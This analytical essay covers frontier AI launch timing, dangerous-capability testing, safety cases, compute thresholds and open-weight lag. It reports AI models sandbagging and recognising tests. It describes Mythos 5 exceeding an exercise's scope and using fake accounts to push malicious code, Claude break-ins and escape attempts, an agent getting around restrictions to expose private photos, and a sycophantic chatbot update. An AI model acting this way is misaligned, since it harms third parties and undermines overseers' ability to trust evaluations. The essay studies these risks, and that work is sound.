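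| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 3 December | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None, because the weights are open |

METR, an outside evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and the same with another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). This looks like a standard allowance, which is easy to schedule but isn't adjusted for what the testers find. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on a minimal set of 38 difficult software tasks, chosen to set an upper limit on its abilities quickly (METR, 2026). The model did so well that METR could not set a limit without developing harder tasks.

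Outsiders may also test a different version from the one that goes on sale. METR, for example, examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped tasks too soon. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, any safety test OpenAI ran before those improvements also measured a slightly different model from the one it released. Most late changes are probably harmless, but a company that makes them just before a launch has little time to test them.

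### Short tests and late documents in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into a week. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI published the model's system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

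In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Some testers had longer, including METR, which had three weeks with early versions of o3, a model OpenAI released that month. Testers of GPT-4 had had six months, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. His answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score, but automation helps less with looking for abilities that nobody expected.

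In 2025, several companies released models without the usual safety document. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, because it did not consider the model to be a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a card in August.

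When a company releases a model without a card, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the tests or ran them and didn't publish the results. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The law does not specify how long testing must last, so a company can publish on time after a very short test.

### Why testers' doubts did not stop a flattering chatbot

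On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impressions against good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

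The episode suggests that commercial measures can mislead a company about safety. OpenAI was judging the update partly by whether people liked it, and flattery makes people like a chatbot more, so another month of the same trial would probably have produced the same good ratings. The episode is poor evidence that launch dates shorten tests, because OpenAI does not blame a deadline in its account.

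OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely, but it still decides which problems are serious enough. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Theo Browne, who tried GPT-6.2 before its release, told OpenAI the model would stop long jobs to ask about internal details no user could understand. A company could reasonably launch with that fault, which is a nuisance rather than a danger.

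### Launches that companies delayed or withheld

Companies sometimes delay a launch for safety reasons. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model a few days before its planned release, because the company wanted to run more safety tests and could not recall the weights once they were public. The model came out about three weeks late.

Astra's delay in 2026 affected training as well as the launch. OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. When Astra launched, it was off by default for businesses until an administrator enabled it (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic went further and withheld Mythos Preview from general sale.

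Delaying a launch can put a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals. On the day Astra launched, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals. Anthropic faced the same problem earlier, when it held back a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

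Most of these delays lasted weeks or a few months. By 17 November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol, an everyday model that costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same Critical rating for hacking that had delayed the first Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings. The quick succession may mean that the new safeguards work well, but it also means that the rating went from exceptional to routine between September and November.

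Delaying a launch doesn't guarantee that flaws get fixed, either. Meta postponed the April 2026 release of its Muse agent, which carries out tasks for users, to improve security, according to the news site Forkast. Employees still found serious flaws before the launch, the journalist Katie Paul reported in September, citing internal posts. In one case, someone asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Meta did not respond to a request for comment on the incidents.

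### Why rivals make early launches more attractive

A simple calculation shows how competition can shorten testing even at a company that cares about safety. Suppose launching a new model untested would cause $800 million of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If each week of testing and repair halves the remaining expected harm, the first week avoids $400 million, the second $200 million, the third $100 million, the fourth $50 million and the fifth $25 million.

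Each week of delay also costs the company $20 million in sales that nobody else makes and $40 million in sales that go to rivals. Customers lose $10 million in benefits while they wait. If something goes wrong, the company bears a quarter of the harm through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the public bears the rest.

The company gains from another week of testing only if:

(its share of the harm) × (harm avoided that week) > (sales lost outright) + (sales lost to rivals)

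The first week saves the company $100 million and costs it $60 million. The second would save it only $50 million for the same cost, so it launches after one week.

A week's delay costs society as a whole $30 million, made up of $20 million of lost sales and $10 million of lost benefits. The $40 million that moves to rivals is not a loss to society, because customers get a similar product from another company. At $30 million a week, testing is worth continuing for four weeks.

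| Who decides | Cost counted per week | Share of harm counted | Weeks of testing | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $30 million | All | 4 | $50 million |
| Company with rivals | $60 million | A quarter | 1 | $400 million |
| Company that loses no sales to rivals | $20 million | A quarter | 3 | $100 million |
| Company with rivals that pays for all the harm | $60 million | All | 3 | $100 million |

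The numbers are invented, but they show why a common rule may suit companies better than one company choosing to test longer on its own. If every developer had to test for four weeks, none would lose customers to a rival that tested for less, and each week of testing would cost a company $20 million instead of $60 million. The clauses that let a company adjust its safeguards after a rival's release ease the same competitive pressure by allowing weaker protection.

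Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They found that more competitors, or better information about one another's progress, could make the race more dangerous. Public benchmark tables and launch announcements give competitors that kind of information, but customers and regulators need it too.

The calculation assumes that the rivals' models are no more dangerous than the delayed one. If customers move to a riskier model, the delay does less good. The calculation also assumes that testing keeps finding faults, but OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o did not identify the flattery as a fault.

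### When a warning is also an advertisement

Since GPT-2, people have accused AI companies of using warnings as advertising. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping that model and spreading fear, while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Mythos Preview invited the same suspicion, because a security team that hears a model is too good at hacking for general sale will probably want it. The warning became easier to doubt two months later, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

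A warning can be both true and good for business, so whether Anthropic benefited does not settle whether the warning was sincere. Dramatic language and press coverage would follow either a sincere warning or a publicity stunt. A public release a few months later is also weak evidence of a stunt, since a company with a real concern would release the model once it had good enough safeguards.

Claims that outsiders can check are more informative. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts the general precaution behind withholding GPT-2 with Anthropic's specific reason for withholding Mythos Preview, that it could give any customer working attacks on almost all important software. Software makers could confirm the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and Anthropic's digital fingerprints gave outsiders a way to check the rest later.

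Anthropic held its best model back from general sale for about two months, which a company would be unlikely to do for publicity alone. But it gave up less than it appeared to, because it used that time to put the model in front of some of the world's largest technology buyers. Anthropic also added filters before it sold Fable 5 to the public. If it had instead lifted the restriction as soon as a competitor caught up, with no new safeguards, that would have been a sign of marketing.

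Finally, a company using warnings as advertising would tend to leave out unimpressive results and make the danger prominent. Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by Mythos 5.2 in its biology exercise, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. On the sales page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic put its warning about cyberattacks and bioweapons in the FAQ, well below the benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise opens with a promise about professional work. The evidence as a whole suggests that Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was genuine and also excellent publicity.

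Warnings about AI that speeds up AI research are harder to judge. METR's evaluators saw much more internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than they do before a normal launch. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on the removed material. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

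## Whether a model's danger can be measured before launch

An extra month of testing helps only if the tests can find the danger. Requiring approval from an outside authority has the same weakness, because the authority needs evidence it can judge. Current tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it is unable to, and weaker still as evidence of how it will behave when nothing in its input suggests it is being monitored.

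Developers rely mainly on four kinds of test.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test: written questions with known answers | Whether the model can solve problems that specialists find hard | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Expert red-teaming: specialists play the attacker | That someone can get dangerous help from the model, if the specialists succeed | How often that would happen, and how much a less skilled person would gain |
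| Uplift trial: people attempt a task with or without the model | How much the model helps the average participant | Small effects, rare successes and the abilities of newer models |
| Simulated cyber operation: the model attacks a practice network | Whether the model can carry out an attack by itself | How it would fare against defenders who fight back, or with its safeguards on |

### Uplift trials in biology

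Knowledge tests make models look very dangerous, but they may overstate how much a model would help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions chosen to match their specialities. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. In one design described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model, and researchers compare their success rates.

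The best laboratory evidence comes from a randomised trial in Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. About half could use the leading AI models of the time, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

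The main result is less reassuring than it looks. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

A 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, from −8.8 to +6.1 points. As a ratio, AI could have cut the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. These ranges are approximate because there were so few successes. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,000 per group. Yet in the earlier example of 20 groups seeking a biological weapon, a one-point rise added an attack every five years.

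AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). The two trials are compatible if practical skill is the main obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study of written plans, run by Amazon. The 527 participants planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in a fictional scenario. Most had some relevant coursework but no degree in the subject. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third began with the internet and revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts graded the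 plans without knowing who had used the model.

The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, where 49 people used the model from the start and 90 began without it, the researchers found no material improvement. Experts still rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans made with its help. Amazon then added training and filters against the radiological risk and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

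This strict standard guards against false alarms, but a study that finds no material uplift can miss a real, smaller effect. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions. The study is still a big improvement on earlier ones. RAND's study, which found no significant effect with models from the summer of 2023, had only 15 teams.

Companies know more about their models' dangers than they publish. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). An outside examiner would need those results in full. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no AI company's model report met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

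### Government tests of hacking ability

Cyber tests give clearer results because the model can carry out the whole task on a practice network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company that would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, as Yellow reports in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

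Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But one success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, so AISI built harder ones with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The difference is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

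Private testers measured a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the first Astra with Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "elite".

However, the results depend heavily on the choice of test. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 39% on the replacement that OpenAI built from more recent flaws. A regulator that kept using one published test would soon learn little from it.

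AISI switched off the safeguards for its tests on Zero Energy, so the results show what someone could do with stolen weights or a complete jailbreak, not what an ordinary customer could do. An approval decision needs both this measure of the model's ability, which shows how much damage is possible, and separate tests of how hard the safeguards make it for an attacker to use that ability.

### Safety cases, and why reactors are easier to analyse

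A regulator also needs an argument that connects the test results to a decision, which safety cases are meant to supply. They spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that companies were following design rules without thinking about the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

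One hypothetical safety case covers a model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the model is too weak to cause such an event, and supports this with capability tests, reports from outside attackers and a forecast of how much users might improve the model after release. The forecast includes a margin for a year of better prompting and tools. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

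The evidence in this argument might persuade a reviewer that a model is weak, but nobody knows how to turn it into a probability as small as the objective's 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues present the example only as a sketch and acknowledge that critics think safety cases can give false assurance even in older industries.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the small probability of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts because each part has a known job. A pump can leak, stop running or fail to start, and operators have records of how often similar pumps have done so. Engineers also know how the pump connects to the rest of the reactor and can use physics to work out what happens to the fuel if the pump fails.

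Training spreads each of a model's abilities across a huge number of weights, so the weights do not have separate jobs in this way. No weight has a record of past failures, and a model can give a harmful answer without any weight breaking. A new round of training can change the model's behaviour throughout, so measurements of the old version may no longer apply.

Some of the safeguards around a model can be tested before launch, much like a reactor's safety equipment. A developer can measure how often a monitor misses a known kind of attack, or check that a test machine has no connection to the internet. These measurements predict accidents better than misuse, because an attacker who studies a filter may find a way to beat it every time.

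### Do company frameworks imply unreasonable confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and conclude that AI companies do not understand their models well enough to call the risk acceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, but the views are the writers' own.

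A company can test only for dangers it has thought of. A test shows the minimum a model can do, because someone may later find ways to make it do more, or the model may have held back during the test. A company that treats a low score as proof of safety is therefore claiming to know more than it does. If it then releases the model, it is also assuming that every danger it didn't test for is small, usually without estimating the risk numerically.

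Collman and colleagues' clearest example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic's framework left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. Yet the same document promised to make a compelling case that no danger outside the tests posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including an allowance for the unknown, and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefits. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

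The reply is that a tester can find out whether a model can do something without a full theory of how it works. Someone who knows nothing about how a chess program works can see that it loses to beginners. Similarly, if a model repeatedly fails at a step that every route to a weapon requires, a regulator can conclude that the model adds little to the danger of such a weapon. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and most company frameworks implicitly rely on it.

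The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability works only if the testers have found the essential steps, got the model's best performance and left a margin for later improvements. These conditions are realistic for a weak model but become harder to meet as the model improves, and the argument fails once the model passes the test. OpenAI could not argue that Astra was unable to attack well-defended systems, so it had to argue that its safeguards would hold and that the model would not misuse its abilities. Both claims depend much more than an inability argument does on understanding the model and the people who might attack it.

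Collman and colleagues are therefore more persuasive about the newest models than about most of those on sale when they wrote. Their demand for numbers is harder to assess. An estimate of the unknown would be largely a guess, and a precise figure could mislead people who did not know that. But a company that published a wide range, with its reasons, would give a regulator more to question than one that wrote only "low". The problem extends beyond a few companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, although this listing is an early step in ordinary risk management.

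### Models that can tell they are in a test

A frontier model, unlike an aircraft part or a laboratory animal, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. It may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more.

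A dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows how much this can matter. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

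Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Customers should see the improvement too if training caused it, but may not if awareness of the test did. The same doubt applies to the fall in escape attempts between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and to Astra's perfect record with OpenAI's decoy systems.

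A model that mistakes the real world for a test may also do things it would otherwise avoid, as in the four break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation. Misbehaviour in an artificial test is therefore still a warning, even if the model had identified it as a test.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by examining real use, where there is no test to recognise, but they have to search enormous records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but overlooked relevant transcripts containing a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is fairly good evidence about what had already happened, but a regulator would need evidence before launch.

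More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, but they can also be more dangerous. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

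### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is one of the most detailed arguments that a company's models are safe enough. Its section on misaligned models resembles a safety case, with eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm from lesser problems. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

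Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called it "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. Anthropic also retrospectively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an 11-month gap in its filters, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is. A safeguard that does well in tests may therefore not be working everywhere the company thinks it is.

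METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

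METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A regulator would want broader access. METR's criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had raised a similar objection to the previous edition, concluding that the February document did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. With much more access in the autumn, METR agreed that this risk had been low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

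METR's October conclusion is an inability argument, so it will hold only while the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. It is also becoming harder to check. In November METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic will therefore need better evidence about alignment and safeguards by the time METR can no longer rely on the models' limited capabilities.

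### Training compute as a trigger for scrutiny

Since thorough tests are slow and expensive, a regulator needs a cheap way to choose which models to examine. Most laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into making a model. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the widely used threshold of 10^26. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warns that better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

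On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a threshold at that level would miss them. Public estimates of the operations used had typically been too high. Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Mythos and Fable could still be above the threshold, because Kaplan wrote "most".

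California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that threshold, it is covered as a company and must publish a safety framework. California also requires a report with each new frontier model, but that rule would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The larger gap is that a rival could build equally capable models without ever crossing the threshold and have no duties under either law.

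The effect would be greater on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which also uses the 10^26 threshold and makes compliance a condition of release. Many of the year's Claude models would not have had to meet that condition unless the government had changed the definition.

Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models, along with many harmless ones. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that figure by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising their thresholds. But raising them would exempt more models like those Kaplan described.

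Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed for pacing, would reflect gains from more efficient training. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than compute alone. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a company could game the measure, as Kaplan feared. The company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

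A regulator could instead use compute only to decide which models to screen. A low compute threshold, combined with a threshold for the company's spending on AI research, would trigger a short set of tests for hacking and biology capabilities. Models that scored high would then need a full examination, however little compute had gone into them. Most of the hundreds of models above 10^25 operations would need only the short tests, and the regulator would no longer miss a small but dangerous model from a large developer.

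## Whether holding back a model helps when rivals follow within months

Better tests could show a company which models to hold back, but not how long doing so would help. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it could decide who used that model, but not what OpenAI, Google or Chinese developers would build next. Holding back a model delays the danger only until another developer offers an equally dangerous one without the restriction. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime.

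### How far behind the rivals are

A rival that runs its model on its own servers can still filter requests and vet customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and was nearly as good at hacking, but OpenAI could still restrict its use. No one could restrict an open-weight model of the same strength, so most researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

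*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to match its score.

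The gap in cybersecurity looks longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) made a similar comparison for Epoch AI using hacking tests. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

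| Measured by | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The difference between three months and six or seven has several causes. Closed models improved unusually fast at hacking in April, so their rivals had more to catch up on. The two studies also covered different models, because Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November, almost three weeks after Epoch's study. Both studies measure the lag up to their day of publication, so it grows until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

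Other measurements fall in between. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) bases its estimate on Epoch's general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

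Raschka's and Epoch's figures can't include models that companies have finished but not announced, so the closed developers' true lead is probably longer. The figures also don't show how far behind open-weight models are in biology, or how soon criminals will learn to use a new model.

### What a delay can buy

Holding back a model can give software makers time to repair flaws and the developer time to build safeguards. Anthropic did both in the two months between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 with filters. A delay may also slow rivals, because they cannot train their own models on the answers of a model they cannot use. But defenders got a head start because Anthropic let them use Mythos Preview first. If Anthropic had withheld it from everyone, they would have gained little except a warning.

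How much holding back a model helps depends on how long rivals take to match it. Suppose a company gives defenders a restricted model at month 0. A defender finds a flaw, and the software maker takes a month to publish a fix. Each month after that, half of the users who still need the fix install it. The table shows how many users remain exposed when an open-weight model of equal capability is released.

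| Defender finds the flaw | Repair published | Users exposed if the equal arrives at month 3 | Users exposed if it arrives at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Month 2 | 50% | 6% |
| Month 2 | Month 3 | 100% | 13% |
| Month 4 | Month 5 | 100% | 50% |

For the first flaw, doubling the gap from three months to six cuts the number of exposed users to an eighth. The table also shows that a head start can't protect everyone, because defenders will find some flaws too late for most users to install the fix.

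A published repair can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers could not do the same with Chrome. Once a model like GLM-5.3 is public, software makers have to deliver repairs almost as soon as they publish them. Delaying the model's release can only give them time to get faster, because the change is permanent once it comes and no delay can prevent it.

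In biology the same timeline looks much worse, because most new defences would take years rather than months.

### What defenders did after April 2026

Defenders used the time, starting with Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found. By 13 November the number of flaws disclosed publicly that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.

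But much of the repair work came after the head start was over. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own tests found that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building attacks and that its safeguards were easy to bypass (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Microsoft's updates grew even larger that autumn, fixing about 1,093 flaws in November and more than that in October (myITforum, *Patching under AI pressure*, 2026).

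In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the FAA within about a week, which suggested that rushed repairs were also breaking things. Google found that exploitation of software flaws had almost doubled, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). If that figure and the count of disclosures cover similar periods, attackers are exploiting roughly the same share of a much larger number of known flaws.

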